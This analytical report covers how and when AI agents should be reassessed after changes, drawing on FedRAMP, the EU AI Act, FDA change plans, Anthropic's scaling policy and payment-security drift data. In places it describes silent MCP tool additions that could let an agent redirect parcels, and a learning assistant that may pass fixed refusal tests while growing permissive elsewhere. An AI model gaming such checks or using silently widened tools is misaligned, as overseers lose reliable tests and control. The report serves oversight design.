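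FedRAMP can reply that automation is only part of what it requires. Companies must review staff procedures and other non-machine resources every three months, and FedRAMP lists penetration testing and bug bounties among the suitable ways to find vulnerabilities. The pilot rules also told assessors to combine measurements with expert judgement. This is a fair answer for ordinary cloud services, since the assessor can question the executives during the yearly assessment.

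The objection is more serious for AI agents, because the indicators cover subjects such as accounts, networks, logs and backups. Supporters could add automated tests of behaviour. If the retailer made 60 varied attempts every night to obtain a refund above the limit, it would reach 3,000 attempts in 50 nights, roughly the number needed to show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. This is an advantage over a single visit, but the retailer could combine the results only if the agent stayed the same for all 50 nights. Running the same 60 prompts every night would also reveal little about other requests.

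### Checks run by the company under examination

In 20x the company writes its goals, chooses its measurements, runs the checks and reports the results, so it can set an easy goal and meet it every three days. It also rates the severity of its own faults, which affects the recommended deadline. If the retailer had rated its April fault 2 instead of 4, that deadline would have been 48 days instead of four. Lunato and Hughes criticise this self-rating as arbitrary in an otherwise favourable article hosted by Knox Systems, a company in the FedRAMP business that employs Lunato.

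FedRAMP relies on independent assessors and customer agencies to limit this. Assessors examine the measurements, and companies must include the assessors' results in their applications without changing the meaning. Agencies can also compare suppliers, and FedRAMP tells companies that they are competing to show better measurements than their rivals. Comparison works only if agencies read the data and can recognize a good result, but FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) only recommends that they review the reports at reasonable intervals. As under Rev5, companies usually hire their own assessors, so 20x does not remove the conflict of interest that Dudley and Burke described.

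Frequent records make some kinds of cheating harder. A company has to cover up a fault only once to hide it from a yearly assessor, but to hide it from a log of checks run every three days, it has to falsify many entries or weaken the check, and an assessor who reads the code may notice. A company that chose a poor measurement in good faith would leave no sign of tampering.

### Passing every check

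A service can satisfy all its indicators and still be dangerous. If the retailer's engineer had added the write permission to both the approved file and the live system, the two would have matched and the drift check would have passed. The indicator on giving users and devices only the access they need might have caught the mistake, but only if the retailer had recorded elsewhere that this tool should never have write access.

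FedRAMP responds by asking for evidence of results as well as settings, such as the attempt to overwrite a dummy record. This narrows the gap for harms that someone has anticipated, but it does little against the thief who combines a change of address with a replacement parcel, because each tool stays within its permissions and would pass the check. Perplexity called its certification another step in its commitment to giving public servants "accurate" AI, but a service can have well-configured accounts, networks and backups and still give them wrong answers.

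## The case for reassessing when something changes

A yearly assessment is partly wasted on a system that has hardly changed. If the retailer had only corrected spelling mistakes in its agent's instructions since the first assessment, the second would mostly repeat it. Supporters of reassessment on change therefore want an approval to last until a material change, one that could alter the assessor's conclusions. This approach requires deciding beforehand which changes are material and making sure that somebody notices them.

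Suppose the retailer makes 40 changes a year, three of them material. If the retailer recognises all three in advance, an assessor can examine each one before it reaches customers and ignore the other 37. But if the retailer wrongly classifies one as minor, nobody is due to look at that change again, whereas a yearly assessment might have found it.

Little research helps in deciding which changes should trigger a reassessment. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether a result stays valid over time. The existing triggers therefore rest mostly on the judgement of lawyers and engineers.

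### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to choose between job applicants. The provider, usually the developer, must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on subjects such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Under *Article 43* (European Commission), the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it. The 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) changed another paragraph of the article but not this rule. The high-risk requirements will apply from late 2027 or 2028.

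*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European think tank CERRE, describes a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The retailer's support agent would probably not count as high-risk, but CERRE's main example also involves a retailer, which buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses the software to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this a likely substantial modification, which would make the retailer the new provider and oblige it to assess the system. Article 43 lets providers of hiring software do that assessment themselves, so the modification would not require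 an outside assessor.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might extend the software to all vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying model. Any of these could change who gets an interview. CERRE wants the EU's AI Office to publish examples of changes that do and don't count.

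The definition is also partly circular. The retailer may learn whether a change affects compliance only by testing, which is the work the trigger was supposed to prompt. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* is more cautious, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A company that followed this wording strictly would reassess after many ordinary updates.

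A system's purpose can change without anyone changing its settings, for example if personnel staff start using a general-purpose chatbot to compare job candidates. CERRE finds it unclear whether such use makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system.

### Changes that the assessor approves in advance

The definition of a substantial modification covers only unforeseen changes, so a provider that describes more changes in the first assessment will face fewer reassessments later. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them at the first assessment.

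The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal version for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. According to Mirto and colleagues, the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

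The retailer could agree on a similar plan with its assessor. The plan might allow a newer version of the same model if that version resists 3,000 varied attempts to obtain a refund above €100 and answers 98 per cent of a fixed set of customer questions correctly. If the new version fails, the retailer keeps the old one or asks for a reassessment. Nobody can lower the pass mark after seeing the result, and the retailer doesn't have to wait for an assessor for each new version.

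Such a plan works only if it sets good limits on the changes it allows. A plan that allowed "any improvement to the model" would cover systems that nobody had seen. Its tests also become outdated, since those the assessor chose in March cannot include an attack discovered in June. The retailer would need to add outside events, such as a newly published flaw in one of its software packages, to its list of triggers.

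### FedRAMP's significant change notifications

FedRAMP used to require cloud companies to ask permission before making significant changes to an approved service. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes this as one of the main reasons companies built separate versions of their products for the government. Companies can now notify agencies instead. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) makes the new process compulsory for existing certifications from January 2027, with grace periods. Companies must sort each change into one of four types.

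| Type of change | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary software patches; updated firewall rules | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on agency data | Notify at least 30 and again at least 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days of finishing and of verifying the change |
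| Change of certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Obtain a new assessment |

FedRAMP automatically requires a new assessment only for a change of class. For a transformative change, it recommends an outside review of the plan if some security decisions need human judgement. A triggering change therefore usually leads to a notice, and the agency has to work out whether its earlier decision to use the service still makes sense.

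FedRAMP and the EU could treat the same change differently. Suppose the retailer switches its agent to a newer model from its existing supplier. FedRAMP would probably class this as adaptive, so agencies might hear about it two weeks later. Under the AI Act, a new model in a high-risk system could be a substantial modification if it affected accuracy. FedRAMP is mainly concerned with where agency data goes, and the data would still go to the same places. But the new model could change the agent's behaviour more than anything else that year. A company that copied FedRAMP's list of triggers for its AI agents would have to add some that concern behaviour.

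During an emergency, FedRAMP lets a company make even a transformative change first and complete the notices and assessment afterwards. Without this exception, few companies could repair an outage. But the retailer's April fault began as such an emergency change. FedRAMP requires companies to keep records of how they classified their changes. Under an earlier FedRAMP draft, a company that had not tracked its significant changes could face a complete new assessment instead of one limited to those changes.

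### Capability thresholds at Anthropic

AI developers also need triggers for reassessing a model when its capabilities change, but nobody can detect those changes by checking a list of settings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out capability thresholds that call for stronger protections. One is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has to evaluate a model to learn whether it has crossed such a threshold, so the company still needs a rule for when to evaluate.

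That rule has included a regular schedule. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), the company finished one round three days late and, in October 2024, lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports on the company's models every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic can also issue updates about individual models between these reports, and it refined the rules for those updates in May 2026.

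Capability thresholds can be hard to apply even after testing. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain measurement, because an unnecessary report does much less harm than a missed threshold. Someone still has to judge which models are "clearly" more capable.

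### Comparing two versions of the agent

Software can detect many of the changes to an agent like the retailer's. *AgentRiskBOM*, the parts list for AI agents, is a structured file that records each tool's permissions and effects, the scope of its credentials, which actions need human approval, what the agent remembers and what it logs. A company that doesn't want to reveal the agent's instructions can record a fingerprint of them instead. Each version of the file gets a number, and a program compares a proposed version with the approved one before release.

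If the engineer had proposed the April change through this file instead of making it by hand, the entries for the customer-record tool would have looked roughly like this.

| Field | Version 1, approved 1 March | Version 2, proposed 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Read | Read and write |
| Effect outside the agent | None | Can overwrite customer records |
| Credential | Customer records, read only | Customer records, full access |
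| Human approval | Not required | Not required |
| Logging | Every call | Every call |

The comparison program reports three changed fields. The fourth row is unchanged but matters just as much, because an approval rule that was reasonable for a read-only tool now lets the agent overwrite records without anyone's approval. The retailer could therefore define a trigger that blocks the release if a tool gains write access and has no approval step. The engineer could then add an approval step, limit the new permission to the length of the outage, or request a reassessment.

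The reassessment need not start from scratch. The EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE uses to interpret the AI Act, says that a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The retailer's 20 tools form 190 pairs, and an assessor looking for dangerous combinations would have to consider all of them in a first assessment. A reassessment prompted by the customer-record tool would only have to cover the 19 pairs that include it. Limiting the reassessment would save much less work after a change of model, because the change could affect how the agent uses every tool.

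*AgentRiskBOM* tests such comparisons by inserting 33 changes, such as a new tool, a wider permission or a missing approval step, into descriptions of 13 open-source agents. The program found and correctly labelled all 33, but every change was in a field that it compares. The result shows that the comparison works when the file is accurate. It doesn't show how often engineers would record a real change, and in the retailer's case the engineer bypassed the file altogether.

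A single risk score would make a poor trigger for reassessment. *AgentRiskBOM* scored the same agents with two formulas. The rankings were fairly similar, but the formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "Elevated", only 46 per cent of the time. A rule that required reassessment whenever an agent moved to a higher label would therefore depend heavily on the choice of formula. Rules about specific changes, like the one on write access, avoid this problem.

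### Approval that lapses when the content changes

A company can go further and make the approval depend on the file. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter changes the hash. With a modern function, nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same hash.

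At the retailer, this would work as follows:

1. The assessor approves the configuration file, computes its hash and signs a statement containing the hash.
2. Whenever the agent starts, the software that runs it computes the hash of the current file and compares it with the signed one.
3. If the two match, the agent starts with the tools and permissions in the file.
4. If they differ, the software refuses to start the agent, or starts it with reading tools only, until someone approves the new version.

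Here the altered agent stops even if nobody acts, whereas an ordinary comparison can raise a drift alarm that goes unread for months while the agent keeps running. This works only if the running system takes its permissions solely from the file. If an engineer can still widen a credential directly in the customer database, the agent's access can grow without changing the file or its hash, and the approval remains in force.

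A hash shows that something changed but not whether it matters, so correcting a spelling mistake would cancel the approval just as removing the refund limit would. Separate hashes for each tool, the instructions and the safeguards would keep a small edit from stopping the whole agent. The retailer could also let a manager approve changes to wording and require the assessor to approve changes to permissions. If too many harmless edits stop the agent, staff will probably start approving every change without checking it.

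### Changes at the supplier

The retailer can compute a hash only for things it holds. It doesn't hold the program behind the refund tool or the weights of the rented model, so either could change while every hash still matched. Developers sometimes change their AI models without announcing it.

Even an announced and approved change to one AI system can impair another that relies on its output. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive a patient's alarms should be on the ward. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it on a larger group of patients, within a plan agreed in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system, though unchanged, may now work less well because the scores it receives may differ from those its developer tested it with. It is not clear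 that either system has undergone a substantial modification.

Supporters can answer that contracts should require suppliers to give notice of changes, and that a buyer can often insist on a fixed version of a model. The AI Act helps a little, because companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider what information and access they will give. But CERRE finds that the Act barely covers how companies should tell each other about modifications. A small retailer also has little bargaining power over a large AI developer. To catch unannounced changes, it would have to test the live agent regularly, which means adopting part of continuous monitoring.

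### Many small changes

A company can also move far from its baseline through a series of small changes. Suppose the retailer must request a reassessment if it raises the €100 refund limit by more than 20 per cent, and it raises the limit by 10 per cent every month. No single increase triggers a reassessment, but after a year the limit is about €314.

A simple remedy in this case is to compare each proposal with the approved baseline instead of last month's version. The second increase would then set off the trigger, because it brings the limit to €121, 21 per cent above the baseline. The remedy works less well when the small changes are of different kinds. By June the retailer has added three tools, a sentence about vouchers and 300 help articles, and there is no common unit for adding these up.

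CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. It also argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rule, and warns that the check would add to companies' work. (Its series on AI regulation had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification.) The suggestion reintroduces the scheduled reviews that the position was meant to replace, but with a narrower scope. An assessor could review a list of changes much faster than the entire system. The check would also give the retailer a second chance to notice a change it had wrongly classed as minor, provided the change was on the list.

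### Systems that learn in use

Triggers are hardest to define for a model that keeps learning from its users. Developers have generally trained a model, fixed its weights, tested it and then released it, so each new version is a natural time to reassess. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if the weights changed with every conversation. Such a model would be harder to correct than an agent with a memory, because staff can delete a harmful note from the memory but have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

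Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to help with cyberattacks. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or deliberately updated it. The AI Act's exemption would not obviously cover this, since the provider never planned for the assistant to become more permissive. But because the change is gradual, the modification also has no specific date.

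One proposed reply is to require a reassessment when the system's behaviour moves a set distance from what was tested, a limit the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls a drift bound. For example, a developer could send the assistant 500 harmful requests every week. If the assistant refused 490 of them at the assessment, the developer could require a reassessment when the number fell below 475. Chance alone would very rarely cause a fall that large. The developer would have to keep these requests out of the data the assistant learns from, or the assistant might learn to refuse them while becoming more permissive elsewhere. The bound would also apply only to behaviour that somebody had thought to test.

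Another proposal is to check whether the mechanisms inside the model that produce refusals are still intact. This could reveal damage before behaviour changes, but the Initiative acknowledges that current methods for examining a model's internals assume that the model stays fixed. In January 2026 it also thought that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the leading models, so for now this difficulty mostly concerns future systems. An agent like the retailer's changes mainly through new model versions and edited instructions, tools and stored data, and someone can record most of these changes.

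## How fast payment and cloud controls slip after an audit

Companies that handle payment cards have had regular security assessments since the mid-2000s, and the results are the closest thing to a direct measurement of how fast a system departs from its approved state. These companies follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has rules on subjects such as firewalls, passwords and stored card numbers. Every year a large merchant has to show a qualified assessor that it meets all the rules that apply to it.

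Verizon, the US telecoms company, employs such assessors and sells security advice. Its *2024 Payment Security Report* combines their interim assessment results with those of five other assessment firms. Interim assessments take place some months before a company's formal yearly result. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment, so the interim results show roughly how many had kept every control in place since then.

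### Many companies lapse, but on few controls

| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls out of place | The same share among companies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% | 12% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% | 13% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% | 16% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% | about 11% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% | about 11% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% | about 7% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% | about 10% |
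| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% | about 5% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% | about 5% |

In 2023 only one company in seven had all its controls in place, although the average company had more than 95 per cent of them in place. The figures differ so much because a company had to meet all 252 detailed requirements of the version of the standard then in force to count as fully compliant. If every company failed exactly one requirement, none would be fully compliant, but the average company would still meet 99.6 per cent of them.

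The last column shows the average share of controls that failing companies did not have in place. Its first three figures come from Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2018). The later ones are estimates, made by dividing the average for all companies by the share of companies that failed. In 2023 the figure was about 5 per cent, or roughly 13 of the 252 requirements. The same summary puts full compliance in 2012 at 11.1 per cent, close to the 2023 rate. But the average company in 2012 had 14.4 per cent of its controls not in place, about three times as many as in 2023. Full compliance rates alone would therefore suggest that almost nothing had improved.

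The companies also differ greatly. One in seven met all 252 requirements, but only about one in 100,000 would have done so if companies had an independent 4.5 per cent chance of failing each requirement. Lapses must therefore cluster in some companies, and an average rate of drift would describe few of them well.

### How long after the last approval

Several sources describe the "interim" check as closer to the first round of the yearly assessment than to a mid-year visit. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) describes the companies that passed it as those that passed their annual assessment "at the first attempt". A Verizon director said in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Security Insights with EUCM Speaker Chris Novak* that these companies needed no period to fix faults. The others did, and Verizon's *2016 Payment Security Report* (2016) found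 that an average of 90 days passed between the interim report and the final confirmation. If the final confirmation comes every 12 months, the interim check comes about nine months after the previous final confirmation.

A company that expects the assessor can fix problems beforehand, so its controls may have been worse in the fifth month than in the ninth. However, some failures at a first attempt are not lapses. The rules may have changed since last year, the company may have added a system, or the previous assessor's sample may have missed an existing fault. The table is therefore only a rough measure of slippage and can overstate or understate it.

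Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* removes part of this uncertainty by comparing two assessments of the same company. Of the companies with a successful final report and a later interim one, 28.6 per cent were still fully compliant at the interim check. This is the most direct evidence in the series, but it is more than ten years old and Verizon's later figures use a different method.

Verizon also reported that most organisations fall out of compliance within three to nine months of their last formal validation. A single interim check can show that a control has lapsed but often not when it lapsed, so this range may depend partly on the assessors' experience. Deciding how often an assessor should return requires further assumptions about how lapses are spread over the year.

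### Recurring work lapses most

Security testing had the lowest rate of full compliance among the standard's 12 main requirements in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, only 47.6 per cent of companies fully met the requirement. Companies must scan their networks every quarter, but one in five could not show four passing internal scans for the past year. Companies also commonly failed on penetration tests and software patches.

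The largest gap was in the controls on the inventory, the list of hardware and software that the rules cover. The average share of these controls not in place rose from 11.4 per cent in 2022 to 25.4 per cent in 2023. An incomplete inventory also weakens other controls, because staff are unlikely to scan or patch a server they don't know about. The retailer's drift check had this problem when it used an outdated list of tools.

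Companies did much better at encrypting card data sent over public networks, where 90.5 per cent were fully compliant. This is probably because encryption keeps working once an engineer sets it up, whereas someone has to keep running scans and updating inventories. In Verizon's examples of how this goes wrong, employees change jobs without handing over responsibility for the scans, or a company loses access to its former scanning supplier's website and cannot produce the reports. In the second case, the company may have done the scans and lack only the evidence.

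The ranking also depends on how failures count under the rules. A company that misses its April scan cannot go back and run it, so an assessor will find the gap in December, but a firewall fault that arose in April and disappeared in May may leave nothing for the assessor to find.

The matched assessments from 2013 and 2014 rank the controls differently. Of the companies that had passed, only 48 per cent still met all the firewall rules at the interim check, while 69 per cent still met the testing rules. But testing was the weakest requirement among all the companies assessed in 2014, probably because many of them had never fully met it. The weakest control in a survey is therefore not always the one that lapses most often.

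Not every lapse leads to harm. Verizon found that 27 per cent of the companies with a data breach in 2014 met the firewall rules when the breach occurred, compared with 71 per cent of the companies its assessors examined that year. This gap is weaker evidence that firewall lapses are dangerous than it appears, because the two groups were probably very different. About 43 per cent of the card breaches in data Verizon published a year later occurred at organisations with 11 to 100 employees. Verizon's assessment clients were mostly very large companies, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. Small companies may have both worse firewalls and other weaknesses that attackers use.

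### Why one year is hard to compare with another

The sample shrank sharply after 2020. Verizon's *Methodology* lists 155 reports for 2019 and 173 for 2020. The 2024 edition gives the number of requirements that assessors checked, 15,680 in 2022 and 29,120 in 2023. At 448 requirements per report, the ratio in the 2020 data, that is about 35 reports in 2022 and 65 in 2023. The 14.3 per cent for 2023 would then represent about nine companies, and its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 8 to 25 per cent. The fall since 2020, when 75 of 173 passed, is too large to be due to chance alone, but the companies in the two samples may have been quite different.

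The regional mix of the sample also changed. Asia-Pacific companies made up 9.3 per cent of it in 2019 and 23 per cent in 2020, according to Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022). About 85 per cent of them were fully compliant in 2020, far more than elsewhere. If their share had stayed at 9.3 per cent, the overall rate of full compliance in 2020 would have been about 36 per cent instead of 43.4, so the new mix explains about half of that year's apparent improvement. Asia-Pacific also led in 2017, when full compliance was 77.8 per cent there, 46.4 per cent in Europe and 39.7 per cent in the Americas, according to Digital Transactions. Companies in Asia-Pacific may maintain their controls better, or their assessors may be more lenient.

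The pandemic reduced the number of assessments, and Verizon doesn't consider its 2021 results reliable. In 2023 companies were also preparing for a new version of the standard, which took effect in March 2024. Verizon thinks the extra work probably contributed to that year's low figure of 14.3 per cent, which would make it a poor guide to an ordinary year.

Verizon does not know what share of the world's payment-card assessments its data cover. It also sells help with the problem its reports describe, and low full-compliance figures are good publicity for that business. But the same reports publish the share of controls not in place, which is much less alarming.

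In every year, at least 44 per cent of companies had at least one control out of place, but the average share of controls out of place never exceeded 7.7 per cent. This result holds despite the problems described above. The auditors argue that a good process will keep working after they leave, and at most companies it largely did. Last year's approval was therefore good evidence that a typical control was still in place, but poor evidence that all of them were. A customer who depends on a particular control, such as the retailer's €100 refund limit, would need evidence about that control.

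### Cloud surveys count faults

The *2026 Cloud Security Index* (Andrew, 2026), the most recent large survey of cloud settings, measures how common faulty settings were at 3,000 organisations over the 12 months to July 2026 and how long repairs took. Andrew is head of security at Intruder, a company that sells security scanning.

| | Amazon Web Services | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
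| Weak access controls | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| Missing logs and alerts | 98% | 80% | 82% |
| Services exposed to outsiders | 76% | 64% | 8% |
| Weak encryption | 49% | 35% | 8% |

These percentages measure how common the faults are, so they are weak evidence of drift. Andrew attributes part of Google's advantage to safer default settings, so some of the faults on the other services were probably there when the customer opened the account. The faults also vary in importance. The most common one on Amazon's service, found in 87 per cent of accounts, is that file storage accepts unencrypted connections, and Andrew notes that attackers rarely exploit this.

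Smaller organisations fixed faults within 7 to 16 days, companies with 1,000 to 5,000 employees took 35 days, and those with more than 10,000 took about 10 days. Andrew suggests that mid-sized companies have cloud systems as complicated as those of large enterprises but fewer people to look after them.

Prevalence and average repair time are not enough to calculate a drift rate, because the same figures can fit very different rates of new faults. Suppose that 97 per cent of accounts have at least one access fault on a given day. If faults arise at random, the average account has about 3.5 of them, and if each lasts ten days, about ten new ones must arise per account every month. But the same 97 per cent could come from old faults that nobody intends to fix, with hardly any new ones. An average repair time based only on repaired faults would leave these out.

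The index also gives no direct evidence that permissions grow over time. Weak access controls affected 87 per cent of organisations with up to 250 employees, 95 per cent of mid-sized ones and 98 per cent of the largest. Andrew plausibly attributes this to the greater number of roles and permissions in large organisations. But the figures compare different organisations in the same year, and a large organisation has more chances to have at least one fault. To measure growth, a researcher would have to record one organisation's permissions repeatedly and compare them with those its staff and programs used.

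Payment assessors and Intruder give very different pictures of access control. In Verizon's 2023 data, 87.3 per cent of companies fully met the rule that people may access card data only if their work requires it. The assessors examined only systems connected with card payments and judged them against a fixed list, while Intruder looked for any of several weaknesses across a cloud account. Estimates of how common a fault is therefore depend heavily on what each survey covers and what it counts as a fault.

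### Why engineers bypass their own files

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews at a major cloud provider to explain why engineers who use infrastructure as code often change the live account directly instead of editing their files.

During an outage, an engineer uses the fastest tool available and may never copy the repair into the files. An engineer testing how many servers a service needs may try ten values, and clicking a button ten times is much easier than editing and deploying a file ten times. Engineers also switch on extra logs or temporary dashboards while they investigate a fault, because the files are badly suited to live diagnosis. Each of these changes may be sensible, but drift remains because nobody updates the files afterwards.

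When an engineer next applies the outdated files, the tool treats them as correct and undoes the changes made by hand. An emergency repair may disappear weeks later, when a colleague who doesn't know about it makes an unrelated update. An operator who finds drift should therefore ask why someone made the change before reversing it. If the retailer's engineer had tightened a tool's permissions during an attack, automatically restoring the baseline would expose the system again.

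These interviews explain why drift happens but don't show how often. The paper's 372 cases of drift don't show this either, because the team created them to test its remedy, an AI system that updates the files to match the live account. Five of the seven authors work at Amazon Web Services, so they know these systems well but also have an interest in making Amazon's cloud easier to manage.

### Few studies follow the same systems

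A study that recorded the settings of several hundred live accounts every week for two years would largely settle how fast controls slip after an audit. Few academic studies do this, and those that track change over time tend to use public files rather than live accounts.

*An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,178 changes related to settings over two and a half years in four open-source programs for storing and processing data, or about ten changes a month for each program. The software's developers made these changes, so the count shows how often a supplier may alter the settings its customers rely on, not how often users misconfigured the software.

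*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to measuring drift. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many machines, and developers publish ready-made bundles of settings for it. The study used three scanners to compare early and stable versions of the same bundles and see which faults developers fixed and whether new ones appeared. A company may change the settings as soon as it installs a bundle, and the published files would not show this, but the same method could be applied to live systems.

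The shortage exists partly because researchers have had other priorities. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) reviewed two decades of work and found that early studies concentrated on faults with obvious consequences, such as crashes. Research on security risks and other less obvious faults grew considerably only after 2012. Companies also have little reason to let outsiders publish a weekly record of their security mistakes.

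Vendor surveys supply some of the missing data. Reach Security's *Configure → Drift → Breach → Repeat* is based on answers from 250 cybersecurity professionals at large US companies in December 2025. They reported that fixing a faulty setting in their security tools took 8.3 days on average after they had found it, and 97 per cent said a misconfigured security tool had caused a breach or near miss in the past year. The report's conclusion attributes these incidents to configuration drift, but the survey question covered misconfiguration of any kind. Reach Security sells software that detects drift, and its interpretation makes the market for that software look larger.

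### What carries over to AI agents

The causes of drift carry over best to AI systems. The retailer's April fault, for example, began as the kind of emergency change that Yang and colleagues describe. Staff also have more opportunities to experiment with an AI agent. A support manager who cannot reconfigure a server can rewrite the agent's instructions five times in an afternoon to see which version customers like best, without updating the approved file.

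At the retailer, recurring work would include updating the list of tools, repeating the attempts to obtain large refunds, and checking that the people who approve refunds still read the requests. An assessor with little time could begin with these tasks, since payment companies most often failed at recurring work.

The percentages should not be carried over to AI deployments, because full compliance depends heavily on how many things the assessor checks. If each of the retailer's 20 tools had an independent 4.5 per cent chance of being out of place, the same as the average share among the payment companies in 2023, all 20 would be in order about 40 per cent of the time. It would therefore be wrong to quote Verizon's 14.3 per cent as the chance that an AI deployment still matches its approval, even if agents drifted at the same rate as payment systems.

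The retailer's controls could also slip at a different rate from those of payment companies. Payment companies have a detailed standard, one version of which stayed in force for more than five years, and an assessor who returns every year. The retailer has neither for its agent, so its controls might slip faster. But the agent has far fewer parts than an international company's payment systems, so fewer things can go wrong.

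The largest difference from AI agents is that payment and cloud checks mostly concern settings and procedures. A firewall rule that nobody has changed will normally keep blocking the same traffic, but an agent's behaviour can change while its settings stay the same. The payment and cloud figures don't include such changes, so even an accurate rate of drift in settings would leave out part of what can go wrong with an agent.

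## How fast an AI agent's tools and permissions change

Researchers can measure how an AI agent's connected tools change because developers publish many of them. Permissions are mostly private, so much of the evidence on them comes from surveys by companies that sell security software.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an official registry, a public list where any developer can publish an MCP server under a fixed name. Some of these servers are packages that users download and run themselves, and these change when the user installs a newer version. Others are remote servers, which the developer runs and the agent contacts at a web address. The developer can change a remote server at any time, and every agent that calls it then gets the new version.

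### What the registry records

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared the versions that developers published in the registry between September 2025 and August 2026. The data cover 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. About 59 per cent of the servers had only one version, so the findings on change come from the other 8,900. Of these, 51.1 per cent changed their description, packages or endpoints at least once. For 40.6 per cent, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the wording or destination changed.

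Most silent changes are less alarming than they sound. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) found that about 12 per cent of registry entries changed in some way within 30 days. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten their descriptions, which are at most 100 characters long. Every such rewrite counts as a silent change. For example, the company behind the retailer's delivery-tracking tool would make a silent change if it replaced "Tracks parcels" with "Tracks parcels in 40 countries".

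More seriously, 370 servers (4.2 per cent) kept the same name in the registry while their endpoint moved to a different host, the machine named in a web address. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations. But a hostile takeover would look the same in the registry, and the protocol doesn't notify agents that already use the server.

Among the servers that changed, half first changed on the day they were published. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed. This doesn't follow, because the registry records when a developer published a version, not when anyone installed it. Developers probably correct many mistakes in a new entry within hours, and a user who installs the server a month later would see the corrected entry.

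Servers with a silent change also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding in their code. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both. Program size might explain part of the link, because larger programs had many more findings and the comparison doesn't adjust for size.

A larger gap in the census is that none of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, the entry that describes a tool to the agent. Suppose the delivery-tracking server offers one tool, which looks up a parcel, and the supplier adds another that redirects the parcel to a new address. The retailer's agent can now send goods to a thief, but the server's name, description and endpoint are unchanged, and the supplier of a remote server doesn't have to publish a new registry version. The agent receives the new tool the next time it requests the server's tool list, while a researcher who compares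 registry records finds no change.

The 51.1 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often tools change, because it includes trivial rewording and omits new tools on servers whose records stayed the same. Kraishan also extracted 69,027 tool definitions from the source code of 4,238 projects, but only at one point in time. A second extraction would show how the tools themselves had changed, at least on servers with public code.

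### Tools that changed and servers that stopped working

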